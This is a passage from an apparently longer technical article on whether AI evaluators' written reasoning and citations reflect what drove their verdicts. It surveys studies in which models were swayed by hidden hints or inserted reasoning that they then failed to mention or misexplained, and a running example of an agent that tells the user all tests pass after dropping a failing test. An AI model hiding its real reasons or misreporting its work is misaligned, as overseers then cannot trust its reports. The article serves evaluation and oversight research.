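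### Whether verdicts follow the notes

One way to test such an instruction is to edit the notes and see whether the verdict changes to match. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) did this with 12 models on four tasks. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a rubric of six to eight true/false items, each worth points, and then gives a grade. Because the grade is the sum of the points, every edit to the rubric implies exactly one correct new grade. The researchers changed the entries and asked the model for the grade again, with the student's answer still in the prompt.

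Averaging the published figures for the 12 models gives this:

| Task | Decision fits the model's own notes | Decision fits the edited notes |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Fact-checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting what a program returns | 46% | 30% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise larger gaps of around 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. Their stricter measure counts a case only if the decision fits the notes both before and after the edit, so its figures can't be higher than those in the first column and will usually be lower. On the plain figures, the edits themselves make little difference to grading. More than a third of the grades didn't match the models' own rubrics even before the edits, which is a bigger problem.

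The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, show how a decision can fit a model's notes without depending on them. On the programming task, its answers fitted its own notes 74% of the time, but fitted the edited notes only 17% of the time. It could probably work out the result from the code, so it disregarded a false note. That is sensible, but it means a reviewer who corrects an entry in a rubric can't rely on the verdict changing to match.

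The mismatch largely disappeared when the models passed their notes to a tool that calculated the decision. For an evaluator with a rubric, a program should add up the verdicts on the separate criteria, so that the total score always follows from them. The explanation for each verdict can still omit a cause of that verdict.

### The debate about written reasoning

Since 2023, researchers have had the same dispute about the reasoning that models write before they answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's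 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so reasoning models do not always have low rates. The rates also depend on how cases are classified. In a companion analysis, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

#### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

In stored records, the explanation field is part of the answer, so the more relevant comparison is between the hidden reasoning and the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the hidden reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

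| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, with words related to the hint appearing in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers. This pattern was much less common in Qwen3.5-27B, with 19.6% of its cases in the "hidden reasoning only" group.

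The word search is crude. It counts "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" as signs of a hint, and such words are more likely to appear by accident in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. A model may also mention a hint to reject it. Still, accidental matches can't easily explain why models given similar tasks and hints differ so much. Someone who stores only the answer, without the reasoning, may lose the only text in which an influence was visible.

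Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is no substitute. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models that were listing, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One inserted sentence told the model to avoid Einstein because his name had become associated with pseudoscience. Another gave hatred of humans as the reason. Models that had named the expected item more than 99% of the time did so in only 7% to 44% of cases after the insertion, depending on the model and the type of sentence, so the written reasoning did affect their answers.

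The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models gave the hateful reason in only 1% to 18% of replies and the milder reason in 14% to 71%. They often gave an unrelated reason, such as covering diverse fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the setup describes asking the question in all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. But even Qwen3-8B, which usually left the item out, gave the hateful reason in 1% of replies and the milder one in 14%.

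#### The case that omission is not unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests class incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that affects a large neural network's output, so an explanation may omit a hint and still report other things that affected the output. Their own hint tests on three small models initially gave the usual result, with at least 80% of the reasoning classed as unfaithful. They then examined those cases in other ways.

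One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another test took many samples instead of one. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. Extra samples barely helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

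A stored record normally contains one explanation, so the relevant figure for its reader is the 13% rather than the 90%. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise in this rate with more samples fits incomplete reporting and not occasional faithfulness, but the rate would rise in either case.

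Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two ways a hint can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in that probability when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with reasoning from a run that had the hint. Suppose the hinted answer's probability is 0.10 at first, 0.30 with only the hint added, and 0.35 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

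For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the analysis used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence, which is good evidence against the view that written reasoning is always invented after the fact. It also means that putting the explanation before the verdict doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a label can shape the explanation, which then shapes the verdict.

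Another result suggests that models often settle on a hint early. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a monitor that read the whole trace.

The two sides disagree more about what "faithful" should require than about the findings. The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one matters less to someone auditing an evaluator than to someone studying how models think. If a judge favours answers labelled "expert" and never mentions the label, its explanations won't reveal the bias, whether they are unfaithful or only incomplete.

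### Using an explanation whose faithfulness is unknown

An explanation can still be useful as an argument that a reader checks against the material. For example, the good record for the six-message transcript cites messages M3 and M6. A reviewer can open both, confirm that nothing in between fixed the failed test, and accept the verdict. This check works the same way whether the evaluator reached "yes" by noticing M3 or by distrusting the agent's tone.

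Other uses do depend on faithfulness. Suppose a team wants to know whether its evaluator is more lenient towards agents from a particular company. Finding no mention of the company in 1,000 explanations would be almost no evidence that the evaluator is fair. The team also can't assume that rewording the rule cited in an explanation will fix a bad verdict, since the rule may have played no part in it.

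The team can test for leniency by running the evaluator on the same transcripts with the company's name changed, plus a control run with no change. If 9% of verdicts flip after the change and 8% flip in the control, the name has little visible effect on how many verdicts flip. The team should also check the direction of the flips, because those in the control should go both ways about equally, while those caused by the name may mostly favour one company. If the evaluator doesn't need the name, it is simpler to remove it from every transcript. The team can test cited evidence in the same way, by removing a cited passage and checking whether the verdict changes.

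A reviewer who reads an explanation as an argument can also miss a wrong verdict, even when the explanation is faithful. The evaluator behind the bad record may really have answered "no" because of the clean run in M5. Its explanation would then be faithful, but its verdict would still be wrong, and the reviewer would discover the error only by reading M3, which the explanation doesn't mention.

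## Citations that can be found in the source

An explanation is easier to check when the record shows where in the material to look. A citation resolves if a program can find the place it refers to, and there are four main ways to achieve this. The evaluator can write a message number, or it can copy a quotation that software then searches for. The model's provider can attach pointers to the reply, or the decoding software can prevent the model from quoting anything that isn't in the source. The choice of method determines which mistakes a program can catch, but none of the four establishes that the cited passage supports the verdict.

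### Message numbers

Inspect Scout uses message numbers as citations and converts them to the identifiers of the stored messages. If a transcript is too long for one prompt, Scout splits it into parts. According to Meridian Labs, the numbering continues from one part to the next, so M41 always refers to the same message.

Citing a message by number takes only a few tokens and doesn't require the evaluator to reproduce any wording. But nearly every wrong number still points to a real message. In the six-message transcript, for example, an evaluator that writes M5 instead of M3 cites a message that exists. A program can catch a wrong number only when it is higher than the last message's number, and Meridian Labs doesn't specify what Scout does in that case.

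When a transcript is split, the evaluator reads each part separately, but Scout keeps one list of message numbers for all the parts. If an evaluator reading M41 to M80 cites M12, the number should resolve, even though M12 wasn't in that prompt. Scout also leaves out system messages by default, according to Meridian Labs. If an agent broke a rule in its system prompt, an evaluator with the default settings can't cite that rule.

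Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from Transluce, puts citations inside text fields. According to Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges*, if the designer adds a "citations" keyword to a text field in the schema, the judge must cite parts of the transcript in that field. Docent's web interface turns these citations into links, but people who run judges from their own code have to call a conversion function to get the same result. Transluce says the default schema has an explanation with citations, followed by a label of "match" or "no match".

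Docent's citations are part of an ordinary string, so it can combine them with constrained decoding. But "citations" isn't a standard JSON Schema keyword, so an ordinary grammar requires only a string, and an explanation without citations would satisfy it. A program still has to check that the explanation contains citations.

Transluce now recommends having a coding agent set up the analysis instead of writing rubrics by hand. The keyword is still in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, where it also applies to labels from human auditors. A team can therefore store the passages a person cited and compare them with those the evaluator cited.

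Message numbers become ambiguous when a transcript branches. In Petri, an auditor model probes a target model and a judge model assesses the result. Safety Research's *First audit*, a tutorial for Petri, recommends returning to points where the target hesitated or refused, then trying again with a different system prompt or tool result. Two branches of one audit can then have different seventh messages. A citation to "message 7" would match a message in both, so it also has to identify the branch or use a permanent identifier, as Scout's stored references do.

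### Checking a quotation

A quotation gives a program some wording to compare with the source. If the evaluator supplies both a message number and a quotation, the check can work like this:

1. Look up the message. If no message has that number, record "no such message" and stop.
2. Normalise the quotation and the message in the same way, for example by straightening curly quotation marks and reducing line breaks and repeated spaces to one space.
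3. Search for the quotation in that message only. A match must start and end at a word boundary.
4. If there is a match, store its start and end positions in the original text.
5. If there isn't, search the rest of the transcript. Record "found elsewhere" with the locations, or "not found".
6. Keep the failed quotation in the record, so that a reviewer can see what the evaluator wrote.

These are the results for some possible citations of the six-message transcript, where the output in M3 is "11 passed, 1 failed" and the output in M5 is "11 passed":

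| Message cited | Quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | "1 failed" | found, characters 12 to 19 |
| M3 | "1 test failed" | not found |
| M3 | "1 passed" | not found |
| M4 | "11 passed" | found elsewhere, in M3 and M5 |
| none | "11 passed" | two matches, in M3 and M5 |
| M9 | "1 failed" | no such message |

"1 test failed" is true, but the test tool didn't print those words. The evaluator put a paraphrase in quotation marks, which makes the citation faulty but doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. A plain text search would accept the false citation "1 passed" because it appears inside "11 passed", and only the word-boundary rule rejects it.

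A citation of "11 passed" needs a message number because the phrase means different things in M3, where a reported failure comes right after it, and M5, where nothing follows. Without the number, a reviewer can't tell which test run the evaluator cited.

Normalisation can also remove meaningful differences. If a checker deletes all punctuation, "exit code -1" matches "exit code 1". For logs, changing only spacing and typographic variants is safer than also altering digits, signs or spelling.

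A designer might want to accept near matches, so that "1 test failed" would match "1 failed" in the source. One common measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. These two strings are five edits apart, which makes them 62% similar relative to the longer string. "0 failed" is one edit from "1 failed", or 88% similar. A threshold of 80% would reject the accurate paraphrase and accept a quotation that reverses the test result. Qi and colleagues' evidence-grounding signal, which tolerates small differences in wording, has the same weakness on short strings.

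Near matches are more useful as a separate status for a person to review. Eve, an AI assistant for legal work, has a checker that labels each quotation as found, similar but not exact, or not found. According to its help page, users can jump to the passage if the quotation is found or similar, and should check the document themselves if it is not found.

Eve's *Quote Verification* (2026) notes that the checker skips quotations of fewer than 20 characters. This rule may suit legal documents, because short strings often turn up by accident in a long case file. It would work badly for test logs, where the checker would skip even the whole line "11 passed, 1 failed", which is 19 characters long. Searching only the cited message also reduces accidental matches, without exempting short quotations.

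### Pointers from the provider

When the provider's software builds the pointers, the model doesn't have to copy the passage. Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature for Claude. The customer supplies documents, and Anthropic's software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite. The reply is a series of text blocks, and a block that makes a claim can include a list of citations. Each citation contains the cited passage and its location, given as a character range for plain text or a page range for a PDF.

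Claude writes its citations in an internal format, and software converts them into passages and locations. Because the software supplies the passage, "1 test failed" should never appear as a quotation from M3, though Anthropic does not guarantee this.

For transcripts, Anthropic suggests "custom content", where the customer divides the document into blocks and Claude cites block numbers. With one block per message, M1 to M6 become blocks 0 to 5. The end of a range is exclusive, so a citation of M3 starts at 2 and ends at 3. A program that reads the 2 as M2 will send reviewers to the wrong message without an error, because M2 exists. Storing the cited passage with the block numbers makes this mistake easy to notice. A message with thousands of lines of tool output can be too large a unit, so the customer can split it into several blocks.

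Claude can read a document's title and an optional "context" field but can't cite either. If a team puts the name of the agent's developer in either one, the name could affect the verdict without appearing in a citation.

#### Citations and schemas together

Anthropic returns an error if a request turns on both citations and structured outputs with a JSON schema, because citation blocks have to be interleaved with the text and a strict schema doesn't allow that. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* gives the same restriction for Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock. A request that asks for JSON in the prompt instead will go through, but Anthropic warns that the reply may contain few citations or none.

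Anthropic's alternative is to request one line per field, in the form "field: value", with a citation for each line. In its example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and Claude returns "grass_color: green" with a citation of the first sentence. The customer's program then does the following:

- It splits each line at the first colon into a field name and a value.
- It attaches each block's citations to every line that contains part of that block.
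- It skips lines that don't start with a known field name.
- It checks that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

An evaluator built this way gets pointers to the source but loses the schema's guarantee of a readable verdict. Its task also differs from Anthropic's example, where the answer, "green", appears in the document. No message in the transcript contains the conclusion that the agent misreported its results, so a team would need to test whether Claude cites passages for its own conclusions as reliably as for facts it extracts.

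The two-call design described earlier avoids the conflict if only the first call has citations turned on. Ordinary code can copy the pointers into the final record, so the second model cannot change them.

### Restricting quotations to the source

GopherCite, a question-answering system that DeepMind published in 2022, supported its answers with quotations from web pages. While the model was writing a quotation, the decoding software allowed only text that occurred in the source. This is constrained decoding with the document in place of a schema. Suppose the model is quoting M3 and the quotation has to start at the beginning of a word. The only word that can follow "1" is "failed", so the model can't write "1 test failed".

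Every quotation can then be found in the source, so the check is less informative. A model that would have invented a quotation instead produces a real passage that begins the same way, just as the mask in the earlier example turned "not sure" into "not refused". Without this constraint, the search for the invented quotation would have failed and alerted a reviewer. Provider pointers have the same drawback if the software accepts only valid locations. Both methods protect readers from false quotations but don't show when the model wasn't relying on real evidence.

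### A rubric that requires quotations

RULERS is a three-stage scoring method that requires the judge to give a location and an exact quotation. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested it on student essays, summaries and text generated from structured data, all with human scores.

#### Locking the rubric

First, a language model turns the written rubric into a fixed package containing the traits to score, a checklist of 20 items, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. A program then computes a hash of the package, a short code that changes if anything in the package does. The judge uses the same package for every text, and anyone who has the hash can confirm which version the judge used.

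Locking the package keeps it the same but does not ensure that it is a good version of the rubric. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the conversion three times for each dataset. It produced 20 items every time, but the number that required a sentence-level quotation varied widely. For summaries, the mean number was 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. How much a judge has to quote therefore depends partly on which conversion the team locks.

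#### Scoring with evidence

In the second stage, a program numbers the text's sentences and paragraphs. The judge rates each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The package gives each item one of four evidence types:

| Evidence type | Typical criteria | What the judge must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Local quote | a claim, an example, a grammar error | a sentence number and an exact quotation |
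| Span level | organisation, development of an argument | a passage from a numbered paragraph, with a supporting quotation |
| Global diagnostic | tone, overall flow | a short statement about the whole text, with sample passages |
| Weakly groundable | subjective preference, implicit quality | no quotation, but lower confidence or a flag for human review |

The last type is for criteria that no short quotation can justify. If a judge had to quote something for these too, it could pick almost any sentence and still pass a string match.

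The paper follows one essay through the process. In it, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a group that crossed the ocean to help people after the Second World War. The judge gives it a 1 for grammar and spelling and quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime" from sentence 28. The misspelling is the evidence, so the quotation would fail the check if the judge corrected it while copying. All eight pieces of evidence for this essay passed.

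Another item asks whether the essay uses relevant evidence from the article the students had read. The judge gives a 2 and quotes the student's sentence "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." Finding this sentence in the essay proves that the student wrote it, but not that the evidence comes from the article.

Low ratings are harder to check. The scoring prompt requires clear support for a 2, but a 0 means the judge didn't find what it was looking for, so there is nothing to quote. An evaluator that looks for cheating can quote the message in which an agent cheated, but it has the same problem when it finds no cheating.

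A program adds up the ratings for each trait and divides by the maximum possible total. If a trait has five items rated 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.

#### Calibrating to human scores

A judge may be consistently stricter or more lenient than people, so the third stage adjusts its scores using a calibration set of 200 human-scored texts. A regression model combines the trait scores with other signals into one number. The program then matches ranks, so a text whose number is higher than 80% of those in the calibration set gets the human score at about the 80th percentile.

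For the example essay, the inputs were trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, the essay's length, the judge's confidence and uncertainty, and an indicator for ties. The trait scores average 3.5, and the final score was 4, the same as the human score. Hong and colleagues mention the number of invalid quotations as a possible input, but it isn't in the printed list for this essay. If it wasn't used, a failed quotation would affect the final score only indirectly, for example by lowering the confidence.

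#### What the quotations add

Hong and colleagues measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa. Its penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two scores:

penalty = (judge's score − human score)² / (highest score − lowest score)²

On a scale from 1 to 6, the penalty is 1/25, or 0.04, for a one-point difference and 0.16 for a two-point difference. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance, given how often the judge and the humans use each score. If the actual average is 0.03 and the chance average is 0.10, kappa is 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

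To see what each stage contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Version | ASAP 2.0 (essays) | SummHF (summaries) | DREsS (learners' essays) | WebNLG (text from data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| Rubric not locked | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No quotations or checks | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
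| No matching to human score distribution | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

Without the evidence stage, agreement fell on all four datasets, but by less than without either of the other stages. These losses are small relative to the standard errors, which run from 0.022 to 0.041 for the version without evidence. If we treat the two versions' results as independent, no single loss exceeds about 1.2 standard errors, and the average loss of 0.030 is about 1.6. Requiring quotations may make the scores slightly more accurate, but these figures don't establish it. The benefit for checking is much clearer, because without this stage a reviewer has no quotations to look up.

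The full method did far better than a plain prompt for a single score, which reached 0.458 on ASAP 2.0. The same kind of calibration raised this to 0.541, closing about a third of the gap. The remaining 0.166 isn't necessarily due to the rubric and the quotations. The plain prompt's calibration used only its final score, while the example essay shows that RULERS could also use the essay's length. People often give longer essays higher marks, and none of the three ablations removed length.

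RULERS did not always outperform other methods. With the two Llama judges, a simpler checklist method without quotations agreed more closely with people on summaries. RULERS also used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with about 1,400 for the plain prompt.

### How often citations fail

Hong and colleagues define auditability as the share of returned evidence that passes its check, but they don't report an overall figure. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for legal references in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used DeepSeek V3 to break about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and list the laws, cases and principles relevant to each. Two tax-law experts checked the output for 50 judgments.

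| Type of reference | Extracted | Marked as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Legal principles | 29 | 20 (69%) |
| Legislation, cases and administrative practice | 235 | 11 (4.7%) |
| Total | 264 | 31 (11.7%) |

The total overstates how often the model invented a reference. Twelve of the 20 faulty "principles" are phrases that appear in the judgment but aren't recognised legal principles, so the model misclassified them rather than inventing them. Without these twelve, 19 of the 264 references (7.2%) were not in the source.

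These rates are specific to one inexpensive model from 2025, which the researchers chose because they had so many documents to process. With only 50 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.7% runs from 6.6% to 17.8%. The task was extraction, so an evaluator citing evidence for its own verdict might do better or worse.

#### Filtering out the failures

Piccioli and colleagues built a filter to remove references that aren't in the judgment. Exact matching alone would reject many good ones, because lawyers abbreviate the same law in different ways. Apart from principles, a reference passes if it meets any of three tests:

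1. Its text appears in the judgment once the program has ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. A legal parser converts it to a standard identifier that also belongs to a reference in the judgment.
3. Its number appears in the judgment, with its year within 100 characters.

A principle has to pass the first test and also match a list of 182 principles that the experts drew up.

The filter removed 36 references, 29 hallucinated and 7 valid. Of the 228 that remained, 2 were hallucinated, so the hallucination rate fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. Both were made-up court decisions with the wrong issuing court, but their number and year matched figures in the judgment. The third test is loose enough to let such cases through.

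In an evaluator's record, it is better to mark citations that fail the check than to delete them. Seven of the 36 deleted references were valid, and a reviewer can restore a valid citation if it was only marked. Deleting an invented citation also removes useful information about the evaluator. Deletion makes sense for a large legal database, where users want clean references.

References that pass the filter can still be attached to the wrong point. The experts considered only about 73% of these references relevant to the issue the model had listed them under, although most of the others did appear in the judgment. The model also gave reasons for citing some references, and about one in five of those reasons didn't match how the court had used the source.

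## Whether the cited evidence supports the verdict

The bad record for the six-message transcript cites M5 and M6 accurately, but its verdict is wrong because the evaluator left out M3, where one test failed.

Citations can fail to justify a verdict in at least three ways:

| Failure | Example | Where a reader can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant citation | The verdict is that the agent misreported the results, and the record cites M2, where the agent edits the code. | in the cited message |
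| Support for a weaker claim | The record cites M5 to show that all the tests pass, but M5 covers only the tests in the second run. | in the cited message, with some care |
| Omitted counter-evidence | The verdict is that the agent reported honestly, and the record leaves out M3. | only in a message that the record doesn't cite |

Readers can easily miss that a cited passage supports only a weaker claim, because the passage is on topic and they fill the gap themselves. In the FEVER fact-checking dataset, one claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, but a sentence from a different page is needed to establish that this county is the most populous.

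Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. This is a good test for irrelevant and weak citations, but it can't expose omitted counter-evidence, because the annotator sets aside everything outside the selection. A record can even omit counter-evidence from a message it quotes accurately, for example by quoting "11 passed" from M3 and stopping before the comma.

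A set of citations is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the verdict, even if it omits other relevant evidence. For 1% of FEVER's claims, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against their lists, 95.42% of the sentences that ordinary annotators chose were right, but these covered only 72.36% of the evidence. Most of the worst gaps were harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert listed 34 sentences, mostly about films he had been in, when one would have been enough.

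### Verdicts of absence

One quotation can prove that something happened, but no quotation can prove that something never did. If the question is whether the agent disclosed the failed test, "yes" needs only the message in which it did so. "No" is a claim about every message, so there is nothing to quote. The record can instead give the range searched and the passages that came closest:

| Field | Content |
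|---|---|
| Verdict | no disclosure found |
| Range searched | M1 to M6, including the agent's messages M2, M4 and M6 |
| Nearest candidate | M6, "All tests pass", which describes the results but doesn't mention the failure |
| Nearest candidate | M4, where the agent reruns only the passing tests, which implies that others failed but doesn't tell the user |

The candidates give a reviewer specific points to dispute. For example, a reviewer who thinks M4 amounts to a disclosure can say so without rereading the whole transcript.

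Software should fill in the range, because it has a record of which messages it put in the prompt. The range shows what the evaluator had access to, though not what it missed. It should also show gaps. If a pipeline splits a long transcript into five parts, can't read the evaluator's reply for one part, and finds nothing in the other four, the verdict is "not found in four of the five parts".

FEVER's "not enough information" label is a verdict of absence too. It means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim, but in practice it meant that an annotator had found nothing in the recommended two or three minutes. After the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, volunteers examined sentences that the competing systems had found for 618 claims. Only 3 claims had been wrongly labelled "supported" or "refuted". But 87 labelled "not enough information"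 needed a new label, because the systems had found sentences that supported 44 of them and refuted 43, which shows how easily one new sentence can overturn a verdict of absence. These counts don't give the error rate for the whole dataset, because the organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong.

A team can estimate how often its evaluator misses disclosures by planting some in transcripts and counting how many the evaluator finds. However, the share of "no disclosure" verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many transcripts contain a disclosure. Suppose the evaluator finds 90% of disclosures and never reports one that isn't there. If 10 of 100 transcripts contain a disclosure, it finds 9 and returns 91 verdicts of "no disclosure", of which 1 (about 1%) is wrong. If 80 contain one, it finds 72 and returns 28 such verdicts, of which 8 (about 29%) are wrong.

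### The FEVER score

For a claim that Wikipedia supports or refutes, Thorne and colleagues' FEVER score counts a system's answer only if the label is right and the cited sentences include at least one complete set of evidence. A system that correctly labels the Rodney King claim as supported but cites only the sentence about the riots gets no credit. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence as evidence.

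Requiring correct evidence as well as a correct label made a large difference to scores in 2018. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% with correct evidence. On the competition's separate test set, the baseline scored 48.84% without the evidence requirement and 27.45% with it, a gap of 21 points. The winning system scored 68.21% and 64.21%, a gap of 4 points.

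These figures are out of date, but one weakness of the score still matters for anyone who copies it. A correct answer of "not enough information" needs no evidence. Because each label applied to a third of the test claims, a system that always gave this answer would have scored 33.3%, which is more than the baseline. A team that scores an evaluator this way should separately report verdicts that something is absent.

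The score also does little to discourage irrelevant citations. The second-placed team scored 62.52% even though only 22% of the sentences it returned matched the annotators' evidence. The fourth-placed team had 92% of its sentences match, but it found fewer complete sets of evidence and scored 57.36%.

### Citation precision and recall

Another pair of measures looks at each statement in an explanation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, summarise the usual definitions. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have accurate citations. Here is an invented explanation for the six-message transcript:

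| Statement | Citations | Which ones support it |
|---|---|---|
| One test failed in the first run. | M1, M3 | M3 |
| The agent left that test out of the second run. | M2, M4 | M4 |
| The agent told the user that all tests pass. | M6 | M6 |
| The agent meant to mislead the user. | none | none |

Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 0.60. Three of the four statements have an accurate citation, so recall is 0.75. The statement without one is the most serious accusation in the explanation, but recall gives every statement the same weight.

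Trivial citations can distort the figures further. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. Its answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the actual answer.

The bad record could get a perfect score on both measures. The evaluator correctly wrote that M5 shows 11 passed and no failures. It also wrote that the statement in M6 matches that output, which a lenient checker would accept. Both measures start from what the evaluator wrote, so a message it left out can't lower either score.

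Comparing the citations with a list of the necessary evidence does catch the omission. If a person has listed M3 and M6, the bad record, which cites M5 and M6, has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/2. Recall here is the share of the listed evidence that the record cites. Papers use "recall" for both this measure and the earlier one, but only this one requires a person to read the transcript first.

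### Removing the cited passages

None of these measures shows whether the cited passages influenced the verdict. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that cite parts of their input, define two tests that do. Let x be the full input, r the cited passages, and p(v | x) the probability that the model gives the verdict v:

comprehensiveness = p(v | x) − p(v | x without r)

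sufficiency = p(v | x) − p(v | r alone)

Suppose an evaluator says that the agent misreported its results and cites M3 and M6. The probability of this verdict is 0.92 on the full transcript, 0.15 without the two messages and 0.88 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.15, or 0.77, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88, or 0.04. The citations do well on both tests, because a high value is good for comprehensiveness and a low value is good for sufficiency. (Comprehensiveness in this sense is about influence on the model. It doesn't mean that the citations are complete.)

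If the evaluator explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict's token probabilities are usually too close to 1 to be useful here. A team can instead run the evaluator 50 times on each version and count the "yes" verdicts. If 46 runs return "yes", the probability of "yes" is about 0.92.

#### What the two numbers leave open

A large drop after deleting a pair of messages doesn't show that both mattered. Without M6, the agent never claims that all tests pass, so it has misreported nothing and the verdict should change whether or not M3 is deleted. An evaluator that ignored M3 and distrusted the tone of M6 could produce the same 0.92, 0.15 and 0.88. Deleting only M3 would help show whether the evaluator used it.

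A small drop is also ambiguous. If the failed test also appeared in a later log, the evaluator could use that log to reach the same verdict without M3, even though it had relied on M3 the first time.

Deleting text can also change a model's output regardless of what the text contains, so the test needs a control. DeYoung and colleagues compared deleting words that the explanation method LIME ranked as important with deleting words chosen at random. On FEVER claims, deleting LIME's words lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 0.212, against 0.034 for random words. On film reviews, the figures were 0.187 and 0.058, so deleting random words had almost a third as much effect as deleting LIME's. For a transcript, the control is to delete the same number of uncited messages of similar length.

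#### Influence without correctness

The tests compare the model's outputs only with each other, so a wrong verdict can pass them. For example, the evaluator behind the bad record might give "no" a probability of 0.80 on the full transcript, 0.30 when M5 is deleted, and 0.97 when it sees only M5 and M6. These results would show that M5 strongly influenced the verdict and that the cited messages are more than enough to produce it, but the verdict would still be wrong.

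Sufficiency is now 0.80 − 0.97, or −0.17. The negative value means that something outside the citations, in this case M3, was pulling the evaluator towards "yes". Some versions of the test lose this information by counting every negative difference as zero.

DeYoung and colleagues also found the reverse case, citations that look right to people but have almost no influence on the model. For one model that read medical trial reports, they ranked words by attention (the weight the model gives each word internally). The ranking scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages that doctors had marked, against 0.014 for a random ranking. Yet deleting the top-ranked words changed the model's confidence by only −0.002. This may be partly because the model was poor at the task.

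### Correct citations that the model did not rely on

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that supports the statement. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as one from a model that read the document first. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that the two cases can't be distinguished by ordinary inputs and outputs, and examines the model's internal components instead. Other researchers change the documents and observe how the output changes.

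#### Planted words

Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to cite its sources, answer questions from five passages. They then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and asked again. In the cases where the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random document.

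The 57% is a raw rate from one model, without a control run to show how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with that control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

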